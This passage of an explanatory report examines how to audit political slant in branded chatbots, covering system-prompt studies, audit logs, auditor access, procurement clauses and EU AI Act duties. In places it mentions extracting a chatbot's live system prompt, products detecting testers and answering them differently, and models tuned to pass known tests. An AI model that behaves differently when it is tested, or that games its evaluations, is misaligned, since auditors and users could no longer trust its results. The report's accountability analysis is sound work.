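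The final dataset contains 2,420 labels on 1,818 instructions, although the paper's abstract gives 3,249 instructions. Only 74 labels were problematic, but they appeared in 34 products (38.6%). All but one product had at least one protective instruction, and 21 had them under all eight criteria. Between 2024 and the end of 2025, the average prompt grew from about 9,000 characters to more than 30,000, and the average number of protective labels rose from 15.0 to 38.4. Anthropic's products averaged 62.3 protective labels and 0.1 problematic ones. Venice was the only company with more problematic labels than protective ones, averaging 3.0 and 2.0 respectively.

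These counts measure what companies write, not how their chatbots behave. A prompt with 40 protective instructions and one telling the model to argue against rent caps would score very well on average. Anthropic also ranked first, and its own model proposed the labels. This may not have affected the ranking, because people checked every proposal and could add instructions the model had missed, but repeating the first round with another company's model would have been an easy way to test it.

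It is also hard to confirm that the collected prompts are authentic. Lin and colleagues found a second copy of the prompt for 50 of the 88 products, and only 22 of those pairs overlapped by more than 70%. Some of the mismatch arises because the copies date from different times and because some collectors left out technical descriptions of the product's tools. A submission scheme would avoid most of this uncertainty, provided companies submitted the prompts they actually used.

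The experts had particular trouble with political instructions. They set aside 29 instructions from 15 products as a grey area, including some to avoid "woke" answers and one for the model to describe itself as able to argue for or against any political position. Lin and colleagues see these as deliberate product choices that may still weaken fairness.

The newspaper's chatbot might pass such a review. AISPA excludes instructions that define a product's basic function, which probably covers the order to answer only from the newspaper's archive. The sentence about local builders names no party and sounds like ordinary editorial guidance. A reviewer looking for political influence would have to read the prompt alongside the twelve articles about the rent cap and test how the chatbot answers when it uses both.

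### What users say they want

In *Who Controls the Conversation?*, Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) sorted 1,309 of these hidden instructions, both official and community-collected, into seven topics, such as the AI's role, values and communication style. They then showed 109 users real examples and asked about benefits, risks, disclosure and control.

Only 11.9% of participants had been completely unaware that system prompts exist. Participants who saw risks divided 100 points among ten risks and gave the most to biased worldviews, 16.4 on average. One participant said they would be "very curious to know if ideological shaping was occurring" on questions about politics and similar subjects.

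About 68% definitely wanted some transparency, and another 21% wanted it in certain situations. Across the times when people wanted disclosure, they chose the prompt's full text in 27% of cases and a summary in 23%. Nearly 79% wanted some influence over the prompt, mostly through settings or ready-made options, and only 8.3% wanted unrestricted editing.

Most participants wanted disclosure, even though almost three quarters accepted that publishing prompts could create security risks and about 40% accepted that people could use the prompts as political weapons.

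This was a small group of fairly keen users, 44% of whom used AI daily, and it is easy to ask for transparency in a survey. The result is decent evidence that people would welcome disclosure, but little evidence about whether they would read it or understand its effects. A newspaper could reasonably start by publishing a short summary and giving the full text to an auditor.

### What a published prompt proves

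Some companies already publish prompts. Anthropic includes Claude's in its release notes, and xAI keeps Grok's in a public repository that records each edit. Neumann and colleagues used the repository to follow changes to the prompt for Grok's reply account during the week of its July 2025 scandal. On July 9, xAI removed an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. It added a similar instruction on July 12 and, on July 15, one not to base answers on the stated beliefs of Elon Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

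A dated history like this lets outsiders match edits to changes in the chatbot's answers, which nobody could do for America.gov. It also makes it easier to hold a company to its word, because anyone can quote the published instructions. But the text comes from the company, and publishing it doesn't prove that the live product uses it. The company could leave out a line, publish late, or have software add instructions for particular users. In a white-label product, the newspaper could publish its own instructions in good faith without knowing what the vendor had put above them.

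Outsiders can partly check whether a chatbot's published prompt is the one in use. They can try to extract the live prompt in several separate conversations and compare the results with the published version. They can also run the published prompt on a reference model and see whether its answers resemble the product's. A mismatch would be a reason to ask questions, though it could come from an update, a different search result or the model's ordinary variation.

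Even a complete and accurate prompt can't rule out political slant from fine-tuning. If the newspaper published a neutral prompt but the vendor had trained the model on one-sided answers, readers would still get slanted answers.

### Tying one answer to a version of each layer

Suppose a reader complains about an answer from three weeks ago, and since then the newspaper has changed its prompt, the vendor has updated the model, and the archive has grown. Nobody can reconstruct the chatbot that gave the answer unless the companies kept records.

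*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes what an audit log should contain. For the base model, the log should record the exact version, its source and any restrictions on its use. For fine-tuning, it should record the dataset version and the training run, linked to the resulting weights. It should also record each version of the prompt, search index, tools and safety filters by number, and when that version went live. Approvals and exceptions should be logged with the reason and the name of the person responsible.

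An invented extract from the newspaper's log might look like this:

| Time | Event | Responsible |
|---|---|---|
| March 2, 10:15 | Fine-tuned model 7 replaces model 6 | Vendor's product manager |
| March 9, 16:40 | Search index 31 goes live with two new editorials | Newspaper's web editor |
| March 11, 09:05 | Prompt 12 adds the sentence about local builders | Newspaper's opinion editor |
| March 12, 18:22 | Chatbot answers a question about the rent cap | Automatic entry |

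The last entry needs enough detail to link it to model 7, index 31 and prompt 12. If the chatbot searches an archive, the entry should also list the passages the software pasted in, because an index number alone doesn't identify them. If the newspaper reached its model through an API, the log would need the developer's exact version name, since a general product name may refer to different models over time.

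To make tampering visible, Ojewale and colleagues chain the entries together with a hash, a short code that a program calculates from a piece of text. Changing even one letter of the text gives a different code:

hash of entry *n* = *H*(entry *n*, hash of entry *n* − 1)

If someone later edits the March 11 entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored with it, and correcting that hash breaks the link to the March 12 entry. But a company that controls the whole log can rewrite an entry and recalculate everything after it, or cut off the latest entries. An outsider who regularly receives a copy of the newest hash can detect such changes, so the newspaper could email that hash to an auditor every night.

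Ojewale and colleagues suggest that each company keep its own log and give the others signed references to particular entries, with a few non-sensitive details, so that the companies don't have to pool their records. A vendor could then confirm that a particular model came from a certain dataset without handing over the data. Conversation entries can hold hashes and redacted summaries, with the full text under stricter control. The team built a small open-source program that shows the basic logging is feasible, but they haven't tested it across a real chain of companies.

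A log shows the order of events but not what caused them. In the example, the answer came one day after the new sentence about builders was added to the prompt and three days after two new editorials were added to the index. To separate the effects of these changes, the auditor would have to ask the question again with the old prompt and the new index (prompt 11, index 31), then with the new prompt and the old index (prompt 12, index 30). This works only if the companies kept the old versions, so a log should come with a rule about how long to keep them.

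### How much access an audit needs

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need to do more than ask a model questions and read its answers. There are far too many possible inputs to try, so auditors mainly find the failures they think to look for. They also can't tell whether an answer was shaped by the model or by the filters around it. A company that knows the test can correct the tested answers without fixing the underlying fault.

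Auditors can have several kinds of access. *Grey-box* access gives them limited internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. *White-box* access covers the model's weights and internal activity and lets auditors fine-tune the model. *Outside-the-box* access covers surrounding material, including training data, code, documentation and the company's own test results. For political slant in a branded chatbot, outside-the-box access is probably more useful than access to the network's internals, because a prompt or an archive alone can cause the slant.

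In one of their examples, an auditor wants to know whether a model panders to users who say they are liberal or conservative. Sample conversations can reveal pandering but can't rule it out. If the model's internal activity carried no trace of the user's politics, that would be much stronger evidence that it doesn't pander. The reasoning is sound, but in practice the test would seldom clear a model, because a capable model will almost certainly register a political identity the user has just stated, whether or not it panders.

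Cen and Alur, by contrast, treat black-box access as the minimum every auditor should get. They argue that answers are evidence about the specific system in use, whereas the same training data or code could have led to many different systems. Black-box tests also expose fewer secrets and still work after the company changes its model. Cen and Alur accept that auditors often need more access, so the difference between the two papers is smaller than their titles imply. But they go too far in saying that black-box results are guaranteed to match behaviour in practice, since a product can detect testers and answer them differently.

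Companies object to deeper access, citing trade secrets, privacy and security. While lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google said there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) favours deep access but acknowledges that it could expose valuable property or security-critical assets to leaks, theft or sabotage. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), however, warns that below a certain level of access an auditor can offer only limited assurance.

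Security is a strong objection to sharing the unreleased weights of a leading model, but it is weak in the newspaper's case because anyone can download the base model. The vendor has a fair reason to keep its training examples from competitors. Privacy is the most serious objection to sharing conversation logs, because people may have told the chatbot how they intend to vote.

Companies can give auditors partial access in several ways. Casper and colleagues describe an interface through which auditors run their own tests on a model without being able to copy it. In another version, auditors write their tests using a mock model and mock data, and the company runs them on the real ones. Auditors can also work on the company's premises, as international nuclear inspectors do. They would work under confidentiality agreements and conflict-of-interest rules like those in financial auditing. The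 newspaper would probably need only a day at the vendor's office with the training examples and logs on a locked-down computer.

### Who is independent enough

Cen and Alur distinguish between internal auditors, who work for the organisation under audit, external auditors, whom it hires from outside, and third-party auditors, whom it neither employs nor hires. Regulators, journalists and the tenants' group are third-party auditors. More independent auditors tend to have less access. For example, the newspaper's own staff can open the prompt today, but the tenants' group can't.

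*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades independence from 0 to 3 in three respects. The scheme was written for AI agents that act with little supervision. The newspaper's chatbot is not such an agent, but most of the scheme still applies to it.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor's AI shares with the audited AI | What the evidence is |
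|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system's own operators | The same model and set-up | The system's account of itself |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | Tools, filters or hosting, with a different model version | The provider's ordinary logs |
| 2 | An outside firm that the audited company pays | At most a cloud service | Signed logs with an outside witness |
| 3 | A third party that appoints and pays the auditor, with enforceable access | No trained component | Records from secure hardware that proves which code ran |

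The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three. Suppose the newspaper hires an outside firm, which earns a 2 for control. The firm uses an AI judge to score the answers, but the vendor won't name the chatbot's base model, so the second grade can't exceed 1. The vendor's ordinary logs also earn a 1:

overall grade = min(2, 1, 1) = 1

Having people score the answers would remove the shared-model problem, but the overall grade would stay at 1 until the logs improved. Adding more AI judges would help less than it seems. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a panel of nine judges from seven model families whose errors overlapped so much that the panel was worth about two independent votes.

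Their estimates of how many faults each arrangement would catch are based on assumed values, not real audits, so the questions behind the grades are more useful than the numbers. They also warn that a genuine record can be incomplete. If the vendor hands over "the rent cap conversations", the auditor needs to know how it selected them and what it left out.

The tenants' group has no proper place on the scale, because it takes no money from either company but has no right of access and wants a particular result. The developer doesn't fit well either, because it knows the base model best but has never seen the newspaper's prompt and has an interest in blaming someone else. A regulator could get the top grade for control if the law lets it demand the records.

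If there is no regulator, the newspaper could pay an outside firm that the tenants' group and the landlords' association choose together. The firm's report should state exactly what it saw, as Casper and colleagues recommend for all audits. A finding of "no instruction against the rent cap" means very little if the vendor showed the firm only the part of the prompt that the newspaper wrote.

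## Duties in suppliers' terms and government purchasing contracts

An outside firm can examine the vendor's training examples only if the vendor allows it, which is much more likely if the vendor has already signed a contract that requires it. Two kinds of contract are relevant: a developer's terms, which restrict what customers may do with its model, and a buyer's purchasing contract, which can require the seller to disclose its changes, allow tests and fix any problems found.

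### What developers forbid

The big developers have different rules on political campaigning. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 ban it, along with lobbying, election interference and attempts to discourage people from voting. Anthropic had a similar blanket ban until September 2025, when it narrowed the ban to deception, disruption of elections and the targeting of voters, to make room for political discussion and research. Google's policy of December 2024 doesn't ban campaigning itself but forbids misleading claims about democratic processes that are meant to deceive. Meta's policy for its open-weight Llama 4 also concentrates on deception, including disinformation and impersonation.

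The disclosure rules mostly concern whether users know they are dealing with a machine. Anthropic requires public-facing chatbots to tell users this, and Meta forbids customers to pass off Llama's output as human writing. None of the four policies requires a deployer to publish its system prompt or to tell users about any political slant it has given the chatbot.

Suppose the newspaper's chatbot ran on one of these models. An instruction to get readers to vote against the rent cap would look like campaigning under OpenAI's policy. The sentence about local builders probably wouldn't, and neither would an archive containing eleven editorials, since newspapers have long taken sides on ballot measures. Under the other three policies, even the explicit instruction might be acceptable as long as the chatbot didn't lie.

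### What deployers may change

OpenAI and Anthropic also publish documents that describe how their models should behave and how far a deployer can change that behavior. OpenAI's Model Spec makes an objective point of view the default on contested questions, but a deployer's instructions can change that default. The late 2025 version prohibits using the models to manipulate people at scale or to erode participation in civic life, regardless of the deployer's instructions.

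Under Anthropic's constitution of January 2026, Claude should by default give balanced information on contested political questions, use neutral terms and withhold its own opinions. A deployer can change these defaults, for example by asking for one-sided arguments on a site where students practise debating. The deployer may not make Claude work against users' interests or deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks.

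Both documents therefore allow a partisan chatbot within limits. They mainly guide training, so the model may refuse when a deployer exceeds those limits, but refusals are a weak safeguard. GPT-4.1, for example, readily took on a partisan role when the system prompt called for one.

### Enforcing the terms

With API access, the developer can scan a customer's traffic, send a warning or close the account, as OpenAI did over Dean.Bot. But it has to notice the problem first, and its scans wouldn't flag a line about builders in a newspaper's prompt. If the deployer bought access through a cloud company, the developer may also have to ask that company to act. Readers are not parties to any of these contracts, so the tenants' group can complain to the developer but generally can't force it to act.

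Once a vendor has downloaded a model's weights, the developer cannot close the vendor's account or scan its traffic. A breach may end the vendor's licence, but it doesn't stop the model from running. To stop it, the developer would have to find the product, show that it contains the model and go to court. Some licences don't restrict political use at all, including the MIT licence under which DeepSeek released R1 and the Apache 2.0 licence that covers many Qwen models.

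Meta's licence for Llama requires anyone who offers a product built on the model to display "Built with Llama", and it requires a derived model's name to begin with "Llama". If the newspaper's vendor complied, the tenants' group could identify the base model by reading a web page.

### What US agencies must ask for

All these terms protect the developer's interests, and a buyer that wants evidence about slant has to write its own contract terms. The US government has gone furthest in trying to do this. On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which sets two "Unbiased AI Principles" for the language models that agencies buy. The principles require models to be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, and to be neutral, nonpartisan tools.

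Under the neutrality principle, developers must not intentionally encode partisan judgments in a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. A hidden instruction to favour one party would break this rule, but the instruction might be allowed if users could easily read the prompt containing it.

The White House budget office turned the order into purchasing rules in memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). The memorandum requires agencies to put compliance with both principles into new contracts for language models. Agencies should also make the relevant terms "material", meaning essential to eligibility and payment, so that they can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

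Agencies often buy through resellers and integrators, and Vought concedes that these companies may know little about the model. How much they can disclose or change depends on whether the developer cooperates. The minimum request to vendors is correspondingly modest:

- the acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which summarises matters such as training, known risks and test scores
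- guides for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

The developer typically writes the first of these and supplies the cards. A reseller could therefore pass on the developer's documents, add a manual and an email address, and meet the minimum without mentioning its own changes. An agency that wants more assurance may request items from a longer list, and only that list covers prompts, filters and fine-tuning added by a vendor that didn't develop the model. It also includes the developer's system prompts and the results of bias tests, such as paired prompts on political topics.

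This puts the requirement in the wrong place. The experiments on prompts, fine-tuning and sources showed that downstream changes can reverse a model's political lean. The vendor that makes those changes is best able to disclose them. A reseller could list its own changes with very little effort. Vought notes that agencies may want more documentation for chatbots that serve the public, but leaves the decision to each agency. Models that agencies get under a free, open-source licence are exempt from the requirements, although agencies should still check them before use.

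### One clause, three versions

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs America.gov, spent 2026 writing a standard contract clause on language models. The clause changed a great deal during that time but kept the same number, GSAR 552.239-7001.

GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), covered all AI systems. Its June proposal, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), narrowed the scope to language models that process government data. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) compares the two drafts. The final text followed at the end of September, and *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes what changed. The table covers the parts relevant to political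 slant.

| | March draft | June draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other companies in the chain | The contractor answers for every company that provides, operates or licenses the AI | Four supply-chain roles, each with its own duties | Duties pass to subcontractors that handle government data |
| Truthful, unbiased answers | "Commercial efforts" to ensure truthfulness and neutrality | The contractor must ensure both | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity; no neutrality rule |
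| Government tests | At any time, with the government's own benchmarks | The same, but GSA must reveal a benchmark if it cites bias against the contractor | GSA keeps the right to test |
| Cost of removing a product after termination for cause | The contractor pays reasonable costs | The contractor pays up to a cap set in advance | The contractor pays up to 25% of the affected order |

Under GSA's March draft, a company that sold an agency a chatbot built on another firm's model would have been responsible for that firm's compliance with the entire clause. The draft also barred an AI system from refusing requests because of the contractor's or developer's "discretionary policies". An agency that wanted campaign material could have cited this provision against a developer's ban on campaigning. GSA dropped the provision in June.

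The June draft divided suppliers into developers, system operators, system integrators and service providers. Each role got a separate supplement, which the contractor had to pass down the chain, a practice called *flowdown*. GSA also tightened the political terms by removing the phrase "commercial efforts", so the contractor had to ensure that the model followed the principles. Pullin and colleagues point out that a contractor could then no longer excuse a biased answer by citing its supplier's ordinary commercial practice, even if that supplier had no contract with the government and didn't know it was supporting a government contract.

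The June draft was also the only version to list the ways a contractor might introduce a slant. It barred contractors from intentionally embedding partisan judgments through the choice of training data, fine-tuning, retrieved documents, system prompts or other settings. An auditor could have used that list, which covers nearly every layer of a branded chatbot, to decide what to inspect.

### Who can answer for the base model

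GSA received more than 75 comments on the June draft, and much of the criticism concerned who should carry these duties. In its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, which represents federal contractors, explained that most contractors integrate or use models that other companies own, so they can't inspect the training data or compel a developer to disclose it. The draft would nonetheless have required contractors to certify, within 30 days of winning a contract, whether anyone had configured the model to comply with foreign rules.

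The coalition went further, arguing that neutrality depends substantially on the base model's training and weights, not on an integrator's prompts or retrieval set-up. The experiments on downstream changes are evidence against this, because an integrator can easily add a political lean, even if it may be unable to remove the one it inherits.

The coalition's proposed remedy is better than its argument. The coalition asked GSA to hold a contractor liable for bias only if the bias is demonstrably linked to something the contractor did or failed to do. The government could look for such a link by comparing the finished product with a reference model. But it would have to prove the link without being able to see the contractor's settings, so the remedy would work only if the contractor also had to hand over its prompt, sources and fine-tuning data.

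Other industry commenters wanted different changes to the duty. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, which sells a platform on which customers run other companies' models, called it "irrational" to make a platform answer for every aspect of a third party's AI and urged GSA to withdraw the rule. BSA, a software industry group, wanted GSA to limit the clause to developers and exclude retrieval and knowledge bases.

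Nvidia objected from the developer's side. It argued that a company that publishes open weights may never deal with the government or handle its data, so it can't accept duties that a contractor passes up to it. If flowdown were compulsory, Nvidia said, contractors couldn't use open-weight models at all. PSC (2026), another contractors' association, also called the flowdown duties unworkable for open-weight developers.

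Each objection is reasonable for the company making it, but if GSA had accepted all of them, no company would have been responsible for some products. For example, an integrator might build an agency chatbot on a downloaded model and connect it to a one-sided collection of documents. The model's developer wouldn't know the product exists, the platform would only host it, and BSA's exclusion would put the documents outside the clause. The integrator is the obvious company to hold responsible for the collection, regardless of who trained the model.

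### What GSA changed

GSA issued the final text as a class deviation, which lets the agency change its purchasing rules before formal rulemaking. Contracting officers could use the text immediately, and it took effect on October 19. It applies to government purchases of chatbots and other products in which a language model is a material feature, but not to AI that a contractor uses only internally.

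Will notes that the clause no longer bans embedding partisan judgments and mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles." Contractors must instead use reasonable efforts to "design, train, and configure" the model so that it answers factual questions accurately and objectively and admits uncertainty. A reseller doesn't design or train the model but often configures it, and "configure" should cover its system prompt and source filter. Although the clause has been relaxed, the executive order still requires agencies to buy only models that follow the principles.

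GSA also removed the four roles. Wiley Rein, a law firm, reports in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) that contractors must pass the clause to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy or operate a model processing government data. The new definition of a subcontractor includes only companies that process, transmit or handle that data themselves. This largely follows Nvidia's argument that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". The contractor remains responsible for carrying out the clause and must use best efforts to vet its subcontractors, keep records of the vetting and report material violations within 72 hours.

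Whether a company handles government data is a sensible test for confidentiality, the clause's main subject, but a poor one for political slant. A company that never receives an agency's documents can't leak them. However, a specialist firm could fine-tune a model on one-sided examples and deliver the weights to the contractor without ever seeing a government record. The firm would seem to fall outside the flowdown rules even though it introduced the slant. The agency could still hold the contractor responsible, but the contractor would need its own agreement with the firm to get the training examples.

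Civil-society groups had worried more about what the government might do with the duty than about which company would carry it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), the Electronic Privacy Information Center and Upturn had jointly objected to the principles. In Will (2026), *'Hallelujah'*, Quinn Anex-Ries of CDT calls the final version a better balance with less room for "political weaponization", but warns that an official could still use the accuracy requirement to pressure a vendor. The headline quotes Jessica Tillipman, who studies government procurement law at George Washington University and thought the principles were technically and contractually unworkable.

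Tillipman is probably right that no contractor could promise a model that everybody would regard as neutral. But GSA could have kept a narrower rule against contractors writing instructions to favour one side. An auditor can check for such instructions by reading the prompt, without having to define neutrality. GSA instead deleted the whole passage, removing its clearest rule against deliberate manipulation as well as the vague neutrality standard.

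No version of the clause deals well with changes an agency makes to the chatbot. In federal purchasing, the agency is usually the deployer, and its staff can write the system prompt. The March draft counted system prompts submitted by or for the government as government data, and its ban on encoding partisan judgments applied only to the contractor. If officials told a chatbot like America.gov's to avoid a subject that embarrassed the president, the contractor wouldn't have broken that ban. But the government tests the product as configured for its users, so the slant could still appear in the contractor's test results.

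### Whether secret benchmarks are an audit

The final text lets the government run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses. The government may also suspend use of the model at any time. Under the June draft, a suspension would have lasted only until the contractor fixed the problem.

These tests have two strengths. First, they examine the product that government staff use, including its prompt and sources. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, a commentary for companies that buy AI, also stresses that a demonstration on a separate endpoint doesn't show how the purchased service behaves. Second, the contractor must make best efforts to provide the tools for testing the live system. This duty is weaker than in March, when the contractor had to provide them.

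Keeping the prompts secret is the other strength, because a vendor can't tune its model to prompts it has never seen. Schools keep exam papers secret for the same reason, but they also publish the syllabus and let pupils appeal.

The March draft had no equivalent of either. GSA could keep its questions, data and methods secret and didn't have to give the contractor the results. The June draft required disclosure only after GSA had cited bias as the reason for acting against a contractor. A company with a low score would have had no earlier chance to check whether the questions were fair, the judge model was itself biased or the result was due to chance.

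The standard is also unclear. Corynne McSherry, the Electronic Frontier Foundation's legal director, told Will that she didn't know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" means and that people could interpret it very differently. The March draft's only example of an ideological dogma was diversity, equity and inclusion, which suggests what the government had in mind at the time. GSA removed the example in June. A contractor that wants to keep its contracts may well adjust the model to what it guesses the current administration prefers, even if no official ever tests it.

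A government test of this kind is better described as an acceptance test than as an audit, because the customer is checking goods against its own requirements. An audit of political slant needs a tester with no stake in the result and a standard that other people can examine. The president's agencies have a stake in how a chatbot describes the president. On the independence scale described earlier, an agency that tests a chatbot it configured would score 0 for control, or 1 if a separate team in the agency ran the test.

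GSA could keep its test questions secret while they are in use and still make the results more credible. It could publish its scoring rules and a hash of the questions before testing starts, then release the questions once it stops using them. Anyone could then confirm that officials hadn't picked the questions after seeing the answers. An outside panel with members from both parties could label a sample of the answers, and the contractor could see the answers that counted against it. These measures would not show which layer of the chatbot was responsible for a result.

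### Terms a newspaper could borrow

Two routine requirements in the clause may be the most useful to auditors. The contractor must tell the government within seven days of identifying a material change that materially increases bias or makes answers less truthful. It must also use reasonable efforts to let the government try a replacement model alongside the old one, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. During that overlap, an agency could ask both models the same political questions and detect a new slant before the public uses the replacement.

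Zava also describes a duty to make available, through a documented API, a summary of recorded steps, including the sources the software retrieved and any switch between models. The duty covers only functions that the system performs and records, and GSA acknowledges that the summary is not a faithful account of the model's reasoning. But if a slant comes from the sources, a list of the retrieved articles would be more useful than an explanation from the model.

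Zava recommends that private buyers copy this structure, while recognising that they lack GSA's bargaining power. The newspaper's vendor might still agree to standard terms that cost it little if it sells to dozens of small publishers. The newspaper could ask for notice of changes, permission to test the live chatbot and a record of which articles each answer used. It should also ask for a full list of the vendor's own prompts, filters and fine-tuning, which M-26-04 leaves optional, and for the right to show all of this to an auditor.

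Promises about the base model are harder to get. When an outside developer retires a model, the federal contractor only has to pass on the news within five business days and make best efforts to provide access to the successor. But the newspaper's vendor has downloaded its model's weights, so nobody else can retire them. The vendor decides when to replace them and can therefore promise the newspaper a month of access to both versions.

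## Duties under European Union and United States law

The newspaper's vendor can refuse any contract term, but it must follow the law. How much the law requires depends on where the newspaper publishes. European Union law assigns each company in the supply chain a role with its own duties. The United States has no comparable federal statute and relies mainly on its general ban on deceiving consumers.

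### Which company is the provider

Suppose the newspaper is in the EU. Under the AI Act of 2024, a *provider* is a company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name or trademark. A *deployer* is an organisation that uses an AI system in its work. The company that puts a base model on the market, normally the developer, is the *provider of a general-purpose AI model*.

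A newspaper that puts its own name on a chatbot made by another company could be a provider or a deployer. Using its own name suggests that it had the system developed, which would make it a provider. The newspaper would probably reply that it bought a finished product and merely uses it, which would make it a deployer. That reply is stronger if the vendor sells the same chatbot to dozens of publishers and the vendor's trademark appears on the screen. The two companies can agree on who does the work, but their contract doesn't determine whom a regulator holds responsible.

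Older guides to the Act often give the wrong dates because the EU amended it in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). EdLaw's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the amended timetable. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains the staggered dates for marking text, and *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, by Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, gives the new date for systems intended to influence votes.

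| Duty | Who owes it for the newspaper's chatbot | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| No harmful manipulation | The newspaper and the vendor | February 2, 2025 |
| Information about the base model | The developer | August 2, 2025 (August 2, 2027 for models released before that) |
| Telling readers that they are dealing with AI | The chatbot's provider | August 2, 2026 |
| Marking generated text so that software can recognise it | The chatbot's provider | August 2, 2026 (December 2, 2026 for products already on the market) |
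| Extra checks on systems intended to influence votes | Mainly the company that gives the chatbot this purpose | December 2, 2027 |

### What the developer must tell the vendor

Under the EU AI Act, a vendor that builds on another company's general-purpose model is normally entitled to documentation from the developer. The documentation covers the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, size and architecture, the technical requirements for integrating it, and the type and origin of its training data. It should give the vendor a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. A vendor could argue that a known political slant is a limitation, but the Act's list doesn't mention slant or require the developer to test for it.

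The newspaper's vendor may not be entitled to this documentation, because it downloaded an open-weight model. Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence don't have to supply the documentation unless the model is capable enough to pose what the Act calls *systemic risk*. The Act presumes this when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The MIT and Apache licences should qualify as open source. Meta's Llama licence probably doesn't, because it requires companies with very many users to ask for separate permission.

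An open-source developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. In the European Commission's template for the summary, developers list the web domains from which they collected the most text. The list could show whether the newspaper's old editorials went into the base model, although a regional paper's website may be too small to appear on it.

The exemption is reasonable in one respect, since a developer that gives its model away can't answer questions from thousands of strangers. Anyone can also run the open weights and test them for slant. But the vendor then has to do the testing itself, and the Act doesn't require it to share the results with the newspaper.

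### When retraining makes the vendor a model provider

A vendor that changes a base model enough becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model and must document the change. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission set the threshold at a change that takes one third as much computing as training the original model.

A standard estimate of training computing is:

calculations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

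A token is a word or part of a word. Suppose the base model has 8 billion weights and the developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens, roughly the figures for Llama 3 8B. The vendor then fine-tunes it on 40,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each and goes through them three times, making 120 million tokens:

original training ≈ 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10²³

vendor's fine-tuning ≈ 6 × 8 billion × 120 million ≈ 5.8 × 10¹⁸

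One third of the original model's training compute is 2.4 × 10²³ operations, about 42,000 times what the vendor used. To reach that threshold, the vendor would have to train the model on five trillion tokens, which no company would do just to adjust the tone of a newspaper's chatbot. Composer 2, the coding model that Cursor built on Kimi, is a rare product that might cross the threshold, since Cursor said that most of the computing went into its own training.

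The threshold is a poor measure of political change. Perplexity used about 40,000 prompts to remove Chinese censorship from R1, and Graham and colleagues shifted GPT-4.1's answers on unrelated subjects with fifty examples of workplace advice. The vendor can reverse the chatbot's position on rent control without taking on any of a model provider's duties. The Commission had reasons to choose computing, which companies can calculate in advance and which tracks how much a model's general abilities might have changed.

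### What readers must be told

The chatbot's provider must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. A label such as "AI assistant" above the text box would normally be enough. The provider must also mark generated text in a form that software can recognise, which helps people trace where a passage came from.

Deployers that publish AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must also disclose that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. An answer about the rent cap concerns a matter of public interest, and no editor reads it first, but it is less clear whether an answer shown to only one reader counts as published. The Commission's guidelines on the transparency duties were still a draft in July 2026, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

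None of these duties requires the newspaper to publish its system prompt, list its sources or disclose a slant. A reader could know that a machine wrote the answer without knowing that someone had told it to emphasise local builders.

### Manipulation and votes

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

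A prompt that told the chatbot to invent studies against the rent cap might count as a deceptive technique. The sentence about local builders almost certainly wouldn't, because emphasising a true consideration is ordinary persuasion. Even for the invented studies, a regulator would have to show significant harm, and it is hard to say what harm a voter suffers by voting against a cap they would otherwise have supported.

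A company can break the ban through either its aim or its system's effect, so an experiment on readers could be important evidence. If eight weeks of hidden persuasion usually moves opinion as little as Velez and colleagues found, many cases based on effect would fail. The Act doesn't require the newspaper to run the experiment.

The Act's most relevant category for a politically altered chatbot is its list of high-risk systems. The list includes systems intended for "influencing the outcome of an election or referendum" or people's voting behaviour, as quoted in *Intentionality Unlocked* by the European Partnership for Democracy (EPD), a network of organisations that support democracy abroad. It excludes tools whose output voters never encounter directly, such as software for planning a campaign's logistics. A listed system can also be exempt if it performs only a minor procedural task,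 but neither exception would cover a chatbot that argues with voters.

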